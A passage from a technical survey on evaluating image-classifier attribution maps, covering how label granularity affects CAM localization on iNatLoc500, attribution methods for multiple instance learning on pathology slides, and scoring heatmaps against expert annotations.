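| 0 | Species | Great horned owl |
| 1 | Genus | *Bubo* |
| 2 | Family | Typical owls |
| 3 | Order | Owls |
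| 4 | Class | Birds |
| 5 | Phylum | Chordates |
| 6 | Kingdom | Animals |

Coarsening a dataset means replacing every pair $(x_i, y_i)$ with $(x_i, c_k(y_i))$, so only the labels change. The value of $k$ can differ between images, provided that no label in use is an ancestor of another in the tree. Otherwise, an image of an owl would fit both "owl" and "bird".

The number of steps measures label granularity only if categories at the same depth are about equally specific. This is roughly true of the biological tree but not of OpenImages, a collection of everyday photographs, where "limousine" is four steps below the root and "bicycle wheel" is only one.

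### The iNatLoc500 experiment

In *On Label Granularity and Object Localization*, Cole, Wilber and colleagues (2022) tested how the specificity of class labels affects heatmaps. They built iNatLoc500, a dataset of 500 animal species photographed by users of the nature platform iNaturalist. It has 138,000 training images labelled only by species, and 25,000 images with a box around the animal, split evenly between validation and testing. Five researchers checked about 65,000 candidate boxes by hand and rejected nearly half.

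Cole and colleagues relabelled the training images at one level of the taxonomic tree, trained a ResNet-50 on them, and used class activation maps (CAM) for the correct category to draw boxes around the animals in the test images. They repeated this for every level from species to phylum. They started each network from weights pretrained on the 1,000 ImageNet categories and made only two passes over the new images, so the new labels adjusted existing features more than they created new ones.

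The score is MaxBoxAccV2, which Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, introduced. It keeps the pixels whose attribution reaches a threshold $\tau$, draws the tightest box around each connected patch of them, and takes the box that best matches the true box $B_n$. The match is the intersection over union (IoU). For a required overlap $\delta$, the accuracy is

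$$\text{BoxAcc}(\tau, \delta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{IoU}(\text{box}_\tau(x_n), B_n) \ge \delta\big],$$

and the final score uses the best threshold for each of three overlaps:

$$\text{MaxBoxAccV2} = \frac13 \sum_{\delta \in \{0.3,\,0.5,\,0.7\}} \max_\tau \text{BoxAcc}(\tau, \delta).$$

If a predicted box contains the whole animal but has twice the area of the true box, the IoU is 0.5. The image then counts as correct at two of the three overlap thresholds.

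Besides plain CAM, Cole and colleagues tried four methods that change the training, for example by hiding patches of the training images (HaS) or pasting in patches of other images (CutMix). The scores, in percent, were:

| Level | Categories | CAM | HaS | SPG | ADL | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 500 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 58.9 | 60.1 |
| Genus | 317 | 62.7 | 61.5 | 63.5 | 63.4 | 63.3 |
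| Family | 184 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Order | 61 | 65.4 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 63.9 | 66.7 |
| Class | 18 | 65.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 64.3 | 64.1 |
| Phylum | 5 | 60.3 | 52.1 | 55.6 | 59.8 | 61.1 |

Coarser labels raised CAM's score by up to 5.1 points (5.2 when calculated from the rounded scores) and CutMix's by up to 6.6. The five methods differed by less than 2 points at the species level, so how specific the labels were mattered more than which of these methods was used. At the phylum level the gain disappeared, with CAM back at its species-level score and HaS 8 points below its own.

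The pattern is unlikely to be noise. When Cole and colleagues retrained CAM five times at each level, the standard deviation was between 0.2 and 0.8 points. Training for ten passes instead of two raised the scores, but the middle levels remained the best.

Classification accuracy, by contrast, kept rising up to the phylum level, partly because the task became easier. The largest phylum has 68% of the training images, so always guessing that phylum would give fairly high accuracy.

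Coarser labels also reduced the number of training images needed by a factor of about 15. With 50 images from each of the 184 families, 9,200 in all, CAM matched the score it reached with species labels on all 138,000 images. However, Cole and colleagues tuned the learning rate on the 12,500 validation boxes, and an object detector trained directly on those boxes scored 83.6, far above anything in the table. For someone who has that many boxes and only wants to find the animal, training on them is the better choice.

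The gain also appeared on aircraft (4.3 points) and on CUB (4.4 points), a dataset of 200 kinds of bird. There was no drop at the coarsest level on CUB, but its coarsest categories are still groups of birds. There was no gain on ImageNet. Cole and colleagues attribute this to its uneven label tree, but most of its categories are also already fairly coarse, which could explain the result on its own.

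### Why the scores rose and then fell

Cole and colleagues found that, with species-level labels, the boxes predicted by CAM were typically larger than the true ones. As the labels became coarser, the predicted area came closer to the true area, and a larger share of the activation lay inside the true box. Many researchers had assumed that fine labels make boxes too small, because the network relies only on the most distinctive part of the animal.

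The box sizes are weaker evidence than they look because they depend on the threshold. The evaluator picks the single threshold that gives the best boxes across all images. If it is low, a map that peaks on the beak can produce a box larger than the bird. The rise in activation inside the box doesn't depend on the threshold.

At the phylum level, the activation inside the box collapsed and the maps broke into many separate patches. Cole and colleagues infer that the network was following the scene, such as land or water, instead of the animal. An argument from Choe and colleagues explains how this can happen even if the network estimates every probability perfectly. A threshold can separate animal from background only if every part of the animal is at least as good a clue to the label as every part of the background:

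$$\frac{p(\text{label} \mid \text{animal part})}{p(\text{label} \mid \text{background part})} \ge 1 .$$

Their example is a duck, whose feet appear in fewer duck photographs than water does.

Coarse labels can push this ratio below 1. Suppose that 100 species, including the mallard, appear equally often on water, and that 20 species have the mallard's brown wing. The probability of "mallard" is then 1% given water and 5% given the wing, so the ratio is 5. If the label is "chordate" instead, the probability might be 95% given water, because few insects sit on open water, but only 80% given a wing, which could belong to an insect. The ratio drops to 0.84, and the heatmap correctly highlights the water more than the wing.

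This fits the fragmented maps, but Cole and colleagues did not test it directly. Pasting the same animals into other scenes, as Yang and Kim did for their benchmark, would show whether the phylum network's output depends on the animal or the background.

### Averaging the maps of related species

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so Cole and colleagues also tried to get heatmaps for coarser labels from the species classifier. They computed a map for every species in the same genus, family or higher group as the animal in the photograph, and averaged the maps. The score fell at every step, from 60.2 for the single species to 59.8 for the genus, 55.0 for the order and 40.1 for the phylum.

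A plain average gives every species in the group equal weight, even those to which the network assigns almost no probability. The gradient of the "bird" score instead weights each species by its probability within the group, which in the owl example is 88% for the great horned owl and 12% for the barn owl. This weighting is closer to the network's evidence for the group, though nobody seems to have tried it on iNatLoc500.

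*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of combining maps. Combining CAM maps raised the localization score on CUB from 61.1 to 63.4 but lowered it on ImageNet from 62.4 to 60.6. Combining worked much better with the paper's own method, CALM, which changes the last layers of the network so that they compute the probability $p(y, z \mid x)$ that the label is $y$ and the decisive cue is at position $z$. The sum of these probabilities across species still has a clear meaning. Adding the maps of all 200 bird species raised the score of one version of CALM from 52.5 to 65.4.

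### Better localization is not better faithfulness

The CALM result also shows why a box score cannot rank explanations. The map for one species and the summed map came from the same network but explained different labels, the species and "bird". The species map scored 13 points lower because it covered only part of the bird.

Kim and colleagues checked the species maps against a more suitable standard, the body parts that distinguish similar species. For 191 pairs of bird species that differ in at most three annotated parts, they subtracted one species' map from the other's and measured how well the difference picked out those parts. CALM did better than CAM on this test, with an average precision of 34.3% against 29.6%, but CAM was better at covering the whole bird (61.1 against 52.5). The annotated parts are still not proof of what either network used, because a network might tell two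 species apart by their usual perch.

In an extreme case, a fine-grained classifier looks only at the beak. If the beak fills 3% of the true box, a perfectly faithful heatmap has an IoU of about 0.03 and counts as wrong at all three overlap thresholds. A heatmap spread over the whole bird would score well while misrepresenting what the classifier looks at.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, moved in the opposite direction from Cole and colleagues, towards a finer question, and did so without retraining. They subtract the CAM weights of a similar class $d$ from those of the class being explained:

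$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d .$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary CAM, and larger values of $\gamma$ suppress whatever the two classes share. When a blue grosbeak is compared with a grandala, another blue bird, the heatmap moves from the body to the wings. On CUB, the share of Grad-CAM's activation inside the true bounding box rose from 58% to 63%.

Finer questions and coarser labels can both improve localization scores, but they improve different ones. A heatmap confined to a bird's wing has all of its activation inside the box around the whole bird, whereas a box drawn around the wing would overlap poorly with that box.

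The change barely affected the ordinary deletion test. The area under the deletion curve was 0.024 on CUB with either map, and on another bird dataset it went from 0.079 to 0.076. Zhang and colleagues therefore masked the top 5% of pixels and measured how much further the probability of the correct class fell than that of the most similar class. On the second dataset, this difference rose from 0.174 to 0.192. The new score partly favours their method by design, since it measures nearly the same difference that the method explains.

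Although coarse labels gave better boxes, they may produce a less accurate classifier. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, trained networks on fine labels and tested them on coarse ones. Networks trained on ten breeds told dogs from cats with 94.7% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for networks trained on "dog" and "cat". For fruit and vegetables, the gain was 3.5 points. On three of the five datasets, networks trained on fine labels with less than 40% of the images were more accurate than networks trained on coarse labels with all of them. Chen, Ding and colleagues suggest that fine labels make a network learn more features. Cole and colleagues could not have detected such a gain in accuracy, because they tested each network only on the categories it was trained on.

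The attribution method also limits how specific the class labels can usefully be. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measured how much heatmaps helped people predict a classifier's decisions on new images. When the classifier relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves, Grad-CAM improved people's accuracy by 34% on average and the plain gradient by 6%. For leaves, where the clues were tiny, the gradient did slightly better (13% against 10% for Grad-CAM). *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests that Grad-CAM's maps are too coarse for such details. A CAM map may therefore cover a whole bird even when the classifier uses only the beak.

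An evaluator can test which regions affect each network's output by covering the head, the body and the background in turn, and recording the outputs of the species network and the order network. If only covering the head changes the species network's output, a heatmap that highlights only the head is correct and the box score is the wrong test. If covering the body changes the output just as much, that heatmap is incomplete.

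### Rare species

iNatLoc500 is nearly balanced at the species level, where the largest species has 2.1 times as many images as the smallest. Cole and colleagues name this as a limitation, since many real collections have a few common species and a long tail of rare ones. Their results therefore don't show whether coarser labels help to locate a species with ten photographs.

Merging created imbalance between the broader categories. The ratio of the largest category to the smallest rises to 24 for genera, 48 for families and 161 for orders. CAM still got its best average score with orders, but an average can hide failures on small categories. The smallest order has 149 training images, which must come from a single species, and each species supplies 25 of the 12,500 test images. If CAM failed on all 25, the overall score would fall by at most 0.2 points.

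When a rare species is labelled only by its order, and that order is large, the classifier sees thousands of images with the same label. It can learn the order well without learning what distinguishes the rare species, so its heatmap may locate the animal without showing how to recognise the species. The missing experiment is to cut 50 of the 500 species to ten training images each, retrain at every label level, and score the boxes for those 50 species separately.

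### Newer architectures

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the comparison of label levels with newer architectures. *Open-World Weakly-Supervised Object Localization* (2023) reuses iNatLoc500, but to compare known species with new ones. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) examines heatmaps of image transformers, but does not vary how specific the labels are. It reports slightly less activation on the background after training with captions than with class labels.

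In the closest work, *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took a ResNet-50 that predicts a broad and a specific category at once and compared the two Grad-CAM maps for each image. The maps overlapped more when both predictions were right (0.51) than when only the broad one was (0.25). Park and colleagues also trained a transformer that groups pixels into segments. On most of their datasets, it outlined objects better when trained with labels from both levels than with specific labels alone. This broadly agrees with Cole and colleagues, but the segments are not attributions, because they are part of how the network processes an image. The gain could also come from having two sets of labels instead of from the broad labels themselves.

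Until someone repeats the experiment, an evaluator with a newer network can run a small version of it by retraining the network at three label levels and scoring a few hundred boxes. This is enough to detect a gain of 5 points if all the networks are scored on the same images. The level with the best boxes is a sensible choice for finding objects, but explaining a decision between two species requires species-level labels, even if another level gives better boxes.

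## Testing scores for parts when only the whole is labelled

Multiple instance learning (MIL) uses the other kind of coarse label, where a tissue slide (the bag) has a label but the patches cut from it (the instances) do not. *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) used four datasets in which a slide had about 10,450 patches on average, each showing a square of tissue 0.13 mm wide.

Most networks for this task have three stages. An encoder, usually a large network pretrained on many other slides, turns each patch into a list of numbers. An aggregation stage combines these lists into one, and a final layer computes the output for the slide. An attribution with one score per patch only has to explain the last two stages. But without patch labels, the evaluator needs another way to check the scores.

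### When one positive patch is enough

The classical theory of MIL gives every instance a hidden label $y_k$ of 0 or 1 and counts a bag as positive if any of its instances is positive:

$$y = \max_k y_k .$$

The rule suits detecting metastases in lymph nodes, because one tumour patch is enough for a diagnosis. It also defines the correct attribution, which gives high scores to tumour patches and low scores to all others.

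Under this rule, adding a patch can never turn a positive bag negative, so no patch can count against a positive label. Hense and colleagues argue that the rule doesn't fit many questions in pathology. A network that predicts survival has to weigh signs of a strong immune response, which point to a longer life, against an aggressive growth pattern, which points to a shorter one. A gene mutation may alter the tumour, the surrounding tissue and healthy tissue further away, and predicting the mutation reliably may require all three. Some patches are also ambiguous on their own, because a benign adenoma and a malignant adenocarcinoma can look alike at that scale.

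### Attention pooling and evidence against a class

A common aggregation stage is attention pooling. It computes a weighted average of the patches' lists $h_k$:

$$g = \sum_k a_k h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}} ,$$

where a small network computes $u_k$ from patch $k$ alone. The weights $a_k$ are positive and add up to 1. If the final layer is linear with weights $w$, the output is a weighted average too:

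$$f(X) = \sum_k a_k s_k, \qquad s_k = w \cdot h_k .$$

Here $s_k$ is the output for a bag that contains only patch $k$. Most studies of slides present the attention weights as the explanation. An invented slide with three patches shows what they leave out:

| Patch | Attention weight $a_k$ | Output for the patch alone $s_k$ | Contribution $a_k s_k$ | Output without the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
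| A | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.67 |
| B | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 1.44 |

The output for the whole slide is 1.2. Patch C counts against the class, but its attention weight can't show this because it can't be negative. Each patch also has only one weight, which is the same whichever class the evaluator wants to explain.

The contributions do have signs. In a network this simple, they are exactly the scores from LRP as Hense and colleagues adapted it to MIL, because their version treats the attention weights as constants. Yet the contributions don't predict the effect of removing a patch. Patch A has the largest contribution, but without it the output rises to 1.67, since the remaining weights grow until they add up to 1 and B dominates the average. In general,

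$$f(X) - f(X \text{ without } k) = \frac{a_k}{1-a_k}\,\big(s_k - f(X)\big),$$

so removing a patch lowers the output only if $s_k$ is above the slide's average. The contribution compares a patch with zero, while the removal compares it with the rest of the slide. Both are accurate, and this difference helps to explain some of the benchmark results below.

### Bags of digits with known evidence

Hense and colleagues replace the hidden labels with an evidence score for each instance, and set three requirements for it. The score may depend on the other instances in the bag. Its sign must show whether the instance supports or contradicts the label, and an irrelevant instance must score zero. Larger scores must mean larger effects.

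They then built bags in which they could assign the evidence themselves. Each bag holds 30 images of handwritten digits. To fill one, they included each of the ten digits in a subset with probability one half and drew the images from that subset. There are three tasks:

- In **4-Bags**, the class is 1 if the bag contains an 8, 2 if it contains a 9, 3 if it contains both and 0 if it contains neither. An 8 therefore supports classes 1 and 3 and contradicts classes 0 and 2.
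- In **Pos-Neg**, the bag is positive if it contains more different digits from {4, 6, 8} than from {5, 7, 9}.
- In **Adjacent Pairs**, the bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, such as a 3 and a 4.

The score is the average of two AUPRCs. One measures whether supporting instances have the highest attributions, and the other whether contradicting instances have the lowest. These are the results for a transformer, in which every instance can interact with every other, averaged over 30 training runs:

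| Method | 4-Bags | Pos-Neg | Adjacent Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Single | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| LRP | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

"Single" is the output for a bag that contains only that instance, like $s_k$ above. With attention pooling instead of a transformer, integrated gradients scored close to LRP on all three tasks and slightly higher than it on Pos-Neg (0.93 against 0.91).

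The middling scores for attention average a high score for supporting instances and a low one for contradicting instances. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) repeated two of the tasks and also reported the AUPRC for supporting instances separately. On 4-Bags, the weights from attention pooling scored 87% for supporting instances but 53% for the average of the two. If the two count equally, the score for contradicting instances was only about 19%, well below the 31% for random scores. The network gives large weights to 8s and 9s because they decide the class, so an evaluator who takes low attention as a sign of contradicting evidence ranks the contradicting 8s and 9s last.

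One way around the problem is to use a network built to sum separate outputs for the instances. In these tests, such a network classified worse than the transformer, with an AUROC of 0.77 on Adjacent Pairs compared with 0.92. Its instance outputs also matched the known evidence less well than the LRP scores for the transformer did.

### An Adjacent Pairs bag by hand

A small bag might contain the digits 1, 3, 4, 7 and 7. A perfect network outputs 1 for positive bags and 0 for negative ones. This bag is positive because it contains a 3 and a 4. The 1 is irrelevant here because there is no 0 or 2, but it could determine the label of another bag.

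| Instance | Known evidence | Single | Drop when left out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| each 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single digit forms a pair, so Single gives every instance a score of 0. Leaving out one instance at a time works here, but it fails if the bag contains a second 3. Either 3 can then form the pair, so leaving out one changes nothing and both score 0. A real bag of 30 images drawn from about five digits has around six copies of each. Shapley values work better, giving 2/3 to the 4 and 1/6 to each 3, but computing them exactly for 30 instances would take about a billion evaluations. The sampling method that Hense and colleagues discuss needs a number of runs that grows with the square of the bag size, which rules it out for slides with 10,000 patches.

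Single nevertheless scored 0.77 on this task, probably because trained networks are not perfect. A lone 3 is more common in positive bags than a lone 7, so the network may well give it a higher output. This is often good enough, because a digit from 0 to 4 has a neighbour in its bag about two thirds of the time.

The known evidence is partly a convention, because all six copies of a 3 get full evidence even though the network needs only one. The transformer had not fully learned Adjacent Pairs, so some of the errors on that task may come from the network rather than the attribution methods.

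### Removing patches from real slides

For real slides, Hense and colleagues ran a deletion test, removing 1% of the patches at a time. A smaller area under the curve is better. Because the network accepts bags of any size, the test doesn't need replacement values for removed patches, which avoids a major weakness of perturbation tests on photographs. However, some of the remaining bags are still unlike those used in training. The training samples had 2,048 patches, and an average slide has fewer than that left once 81% are removed.

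The tasks below are to detect metastases in lymph nodes, to tell two types of lung cancer apart, and to predict from a lung cancer slide whether the tumour has a mutation in the gene TP53. Each area is an average over correctly classified slides:

| Method | Pooling: tumour | Pooling: lung type | Pooling: TP53 | Transformer: tumour | Transformer: lung type | Transformer: TP53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
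| Random | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Attention | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Gradient times input | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Single | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| LRP | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

LRP has the lowest area in every column, and its lead is largest for TP53 with the transformer. That network's AUROC was only 0.75, but attributions can be faithful even when the classifier is mediocre. Integrated gradients did no better than random scores on two of the three transformer tasks.

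The average areas for tumour detection probably combine very different results for tumour and normal slides. About 60% of the slides in that dataset are normal. If the networks followed the any-instance rule, a normal slide would still be classified as normal whichever patches the evaluator removed, and its area would be close to 1. The average could then hardly fall below 0.6, even for an attribution that ranked all the metastases first. Attention's areas of 0.63 and 0.65, with standard deviations of about 0.45, would fit this explanation, in which case attention did very well on the tumour slides. LRP's area of 0.29 is too low to fit it. Unless the test slides were a very different mix, the transformer must have stopped classifying many normal slides as normal once the patches that LRP ranked highest were removed. LRP's scores would then describe the network correctly, but the network would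 not be following the any-instance rule, which holds for metastases. Separate averages for tumour and normal slides would show whether this is what happened.

Steps of 1% are also coarse for small lesions. On an average slide, the first step removes about 105 patches. If a metastasis covers ten patches, an attribution that ranks those ten first gets the same result as one that ranks 95 tumour-free patches ahead of them.

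Slides also often contain the same evidence several times. In *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) searched breast tissue slides for sets of eight patches that alone preserved the predicted class and lowered its probability by at most 0.05. They found at least two such sets with no patch in common on 73% of the validation slides. Removing the first set from a slide lowered the probability by only 0.08 on average. An attribution that correctly ranks one set first therefore gets little credit until the other sets are removed too, as happens with correlated genes.

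### The 2026 benchmark

Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, extended the removal test to ten datasets. Four are for classification (the three above and one on papillomavirus infection), two are for regression on breast cancer slides, and four are for survival prediction in cancers of the breast, kidney, brain and bowel. They combined each dataset with two encoders, UNI2 and Virchow2, and three kinds of aggregation: attention pooling, a transformer, and Mamba, which processes the patches as a sequence. In each of the resulting 60 settings, they compared six methods with random scores.

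They removed the patches in order of attribution, once from the highest and once from the lowest, and scored the gap between the two curves, as Baer and colleagues did for time series. A score of 0 is therefore chance level, and higher is better. Removing the lowest-ranked patches first is a useful addition because it tests whether they are irrelevant or count against the prediction.

When a network predicts a number, the evaluator first has to decide what a positive attribution means. One task is to predict a score for defective DNA repair, which doctors use to find patients who might benefit from certain drugs. The clinical cut-off is 42, so the researchers trained the network to predict the score minus 42. A positive attribution then means that the patch is evidence for a score above the cut-off.

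For every slide, they ranked the seven sets of scores from 1 (best) to 7. Averaged over all settings, Single ranked 1.8, LRP 2.1 and integrated gradients 2.8. Attention, gradient times input and squared gradients had average ranks between 4.4 and 5.9. The two groups differed widely, but differences within the top group were often small. The encoder made little difference, but the type of aggregation mattered a lot. LRP was best for transformers, and Single for attention pooling and Mamba. Attention did somewhat better in classification than in the other tasks, and for tumour detection with attention pooling it wasn't significantly different from integrated gradients.

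Single surprisingly ranks first, even though it ignores every interaction between patches, which violates the first requirement for evidence scores. The example with patches A, B and C suggests why. Single ranks the patches by $s_k$, so it removes B first and the output falls from 1.2 to 0.75, whereas LRP removes A first and the output rises. When the output is a weighted average, removing the patch with the highest remaining value can never raise it, so Single's order is ideally suited to a removal test on attention pooling with a linear final layer. Its rank is therefore weak evidence that context doesn't matter in these tasks. In transformers, where patches interact before the network averages them, Single no longer ranked first.

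Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues recommend LRP for transformers and Single for the other two architectures, or integrated gradients where these methods are hard to implement. They also advise testing several methods on each new application, which is practical because the removal test needs no patch labels and developers can run it on any trained network.

### Why integrated gradients did so much better in 2026

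In the 2024 paper, integrated gradients did about as badly as random scores for transformers, but in the 2026 paper they were in the top group. Neither paper explains the change. Both used the same software package and an all-zero reference, so the method was apparently the same.

Much of the contrast between the 2024 and 2026 results arises because they are averaged over different settings. In 2024, integrated gradients failed for transformers in classification tasks, which make up only 8 of the 60 settings in 2026, so their overall rank of 2.8 is compatible with poor results in those eight. With attention pooling, integrated gradients were already competitive on two of the three tasks in the table above. The new results also point in the same direction as the old ones where they overlap, with integrated gradients ranking considerably below Single and LRP in classification and clearly below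 LRP for transformers.

Other changes may also have helped. The 2024 study used an older encoder, CTransPath, and the transformers may differ in detail. The study also removed patches only from the top of the ranking, so it did not measure how well a method identified unimportant patches.

The all-zero reference could be part of the cause. Transformers contain normalisation steps that rescale their inputs to a standard size. Integrated gradients multiply all the patch features by a factor that grows from 0 to 1, and normalisation largely cancels this factor. The output may then change abruptly near 0 and hardly at all afterwards, and a calculation with a limited number of points can miss the change. The resulting error would depend on the size of the features, which differs between encoders. This is a conjecture, but it is easy to check using completeness. If the attributions don't add up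 to the difference in output, the calculation needs more points. If they do add up and the removal test still gives poor results, the evaluator can try another reference, such as the average patch from normal slides.

### Comparing patch scores with measured gene activity

A removal test shows whether the scores fit the network, but not whether the network has located anything real. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues tested the latter with spatial transcriptomics, which measures gene activity at many points of a slide. They cut slides from four breast cancer patients into regions of up to 10 by 10 patches. They then added up the activity of one gene, either FASN or ERBB2, in each region and trained a transformer to predict the total from the image. The network never received the values for individual patches, so the researchers could use them to check its patch scores.

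They trained on three slides and tested on the fourth, in turn. The correlation between predicted and measured totals averaged 0.80 for FASN and 0.75 for ERBB2. These are the correlations between patch scores and measured activity for LRP, integrated gradients and Single:

| Gene | Slides | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FASN | Three of four | 0.54 to 0.78 |
| FASN | The remaining one | Moderate for integrated gradients and Single, but not for LRP |
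| ERBB2 | Two of four | 0.37 to 0.64 |
| ERBB2 | One | 0.29 to 0.35 |
| ERBB2 | One | 0.15 to 0.16 |

Attention had lower correlations for both genes. The methods that did well in the removal tests also did better against an independent measurement, so their lead is less likely to be only a product of the removal procedure.

The evidence is still thin, because the study covered only four patients and two genes, and the researchers chose genes for which they could train a good network. They also appear to have used the held-out slide to choose the training settings. The label is a sum over patches, so the correct evidence doesn't depend on context, which suits Single. If a gene is more active in tumour cells, any map of tumour cells would correlate with it. Comparing the FASN scores with the measured activity of other genes, or with the density of tumour cells, would show how specific those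 scores are to FASN. For the ERBB2 slide with a correlation of 0.15, the test doesn't show whether the network or the attribution methods failed, but all three methods agree on that slide, which suggests the network did.

### A significance test for patches with high attention

An evaluator may also want to know whether a highlighted patch is unusual at all. Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, test whether a patch with high attention differs from normal tissue. They look up the three most similar patches in a collection from normal slides and take the most central of these as the reference $x_{\text{ref}}$. The test statistic is the scaled distance

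$$T = \frac{\lVert x - x_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma} ,$$

where each patch is a list of $d$ features that consists of an unknown signal plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The null hypothesis is that both patches have the same signal. If the researchers had picked the two patches in advance, $T$ would follow a chi distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom.

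But they choose both patches after looking at the data, and the two choices bias the test in opposite directions. Picking a similar reference makes the distance small, so an ordinary test finds too few differences. Picking only patches with extreme attention favours patches with unusual noise, so it finds too many. Selective inference corrects for this by asking how large $T$ would be among only those datasets that lead to the same choices. The p-value is

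$$p = P\big(T \ge T_{\text{observed}} \mid \text{same attention result, same reference patch}\big),$$

with a further condition that leaves only the distance free to vary. In simulations with very strict attention thresholds, tests that ignored the selection by attention produced far too many false positives, while the corrected test stayed near the intended 5%.

On lymph node slides, the test rejected the null hypothesis for 3.7% of 297 high-attention patches from normal slides and 57.0% of 1,962 from tumour slides. A Bonferroni correction, which is a simpler and stricter way to allow for the selection, gave 0% and 11.7%.

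The main objection is that the test compares a patch with normal tissue but doesn't measure whether the network used the patch. A pen mark or a fold in the tissue could differ significantly from every reference patch without affecting the output. The network might also rely on a shortcut in tissue that looks normal. Nor does the result show whether a patch supports or contradicts the diagnosis.

The 57% includes high-attention patches outside the tumour, so it isn't a tumour detection rate either. With 1,962 tests at the 5% level, nearly 100 would reject on average even if no patch differed from its reference. The researchers estimated the noise from the spread of patches within normal slides, so their estimate includes real variation in tissue. They also kept the setting simple, with attention pooling, slides from one hospital and only large metastases. The test is useful as a second filter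 on an attention map, particularly for discarding highlighted patches that look ordinary, but it can't replace a removal test.

### Training a network to produce its own evidence

Chraki and colleagues try to make attention more informative during training. Their network has two sets of attention weights that share the same encoder and final layer. The factual set produces the prediction. The counterfactual set should lead to a different prediction while staying close to the first. If $F$ and $F'$ are the class scores from the two sets, and $u$ and $u'$ the attention values before normalisation, the network minimises

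$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(F, y) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(F - F',\, y) + \lambda\, D(u, u') .$$

CE is the usual classification loss. The second term rewards a gap between the two sets that favours the true class, and the third penalises the distance between them. Patches with more counterfactual attention are then evidence against the class, which ordinary attention cannot provide.

On the digit bags, the two sets together scored 89.7% on 4-Bags and 84.6% on Adjacent Pairs, using the same average of supporting and contradicting evidence as before. Ordinary attention pooling reached 53.1% and 61.5% when scored by its attention weights, and 87.7% and 78.5% when scored by Single. The new network also classified Adjacent Pairs bags better, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.86, so some of the gain in its evidence scores may come from learning the rule better.

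The comparison leaves out LRP and integrated gradients. In the earlier study, LRP reached 0.91 on 4-Bags with ordinary attention pooling, so special training may add nothing there. On Adjacent Pairs, LRP reached 0.77 with attention pooling and 0.81 with a transformer, so the new method has a modest lead, although the scores come from two separate experiments. On lymph node slides with outlined tumours, where the score covers only supporting evidence, one version of the method raised the AUPRC from 93.2% to 94.8% and the other lowered it to 91.7%.

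The factual and counterfactual attention maps also aren't reliably similar, although the third term of the formula is meant to keep them close. On breast tissue slides, their correlation was −0.67 in one version. In the other it averaged 0.20 but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.63. A user therefore can't assume that the counterfactual map shows a minimal change to the factual one.

Training for better evidence produces a new network, so it doesn't help a hospital that has to explain one already in use. For a new project, the developer could train an ordinary network and one designed to give better evidence on the same slides, then apply LRP and Single to each. If LRP on the ordinary network does as well in a removal test as the other network's built-in maps, the extra training isn't worth doing.

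## Comparing heatmaps with expert annotations and independent measurements

When experts have outlined the tumour in an image, an evaluator can compare a heatmap with the outline without removing patches or retraining the network. The scores measure localization, but they also depend on the tumour's size and position.

### Pointing game, share inside the outline, precision and recall

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. It uses photographs that show several kinds of object and checks only whether a map's highest-scoring pixel falls on the target object. They averaged the hit rates over categories, so a rare category counted as much as a common one. They also accepted peaks up to 15 pixels outside the object, because some of the maps were only seven cells across.

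The share of attribution inside the outline, $E$, takes the whole map into account. It resembles the score Zhou and colleagues used for planted features, but the region is the set $M$ of outlined pixels, and only positive attributions count.

How often heatmaps peak inside the annotated region can differ widely from how much of their attribution falls there. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) computed Grad-CAM maps for a network that classifies brain tumours by type. The peak lay inside the tumour in 27% of scans, but the tumour received only 11% of the attribution.

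Pixel-level precision and recall treat the pixels as a sorted list in which the outlined ones are the positives. Most lesions are small, so this list is imbalanced even if half of the patients are ill. Take an image of 10,000 pixels with a lesion on 100 of them. A threshold that marks 80% of the lesion and 10% of everything else marks 80 + 990 pixels, and the precision is 80/1,070, or 7.5%. With a target that covers a share $\pi$ of the image, recall $r$ and a false-positive rate $q$,

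$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\,q}.$$

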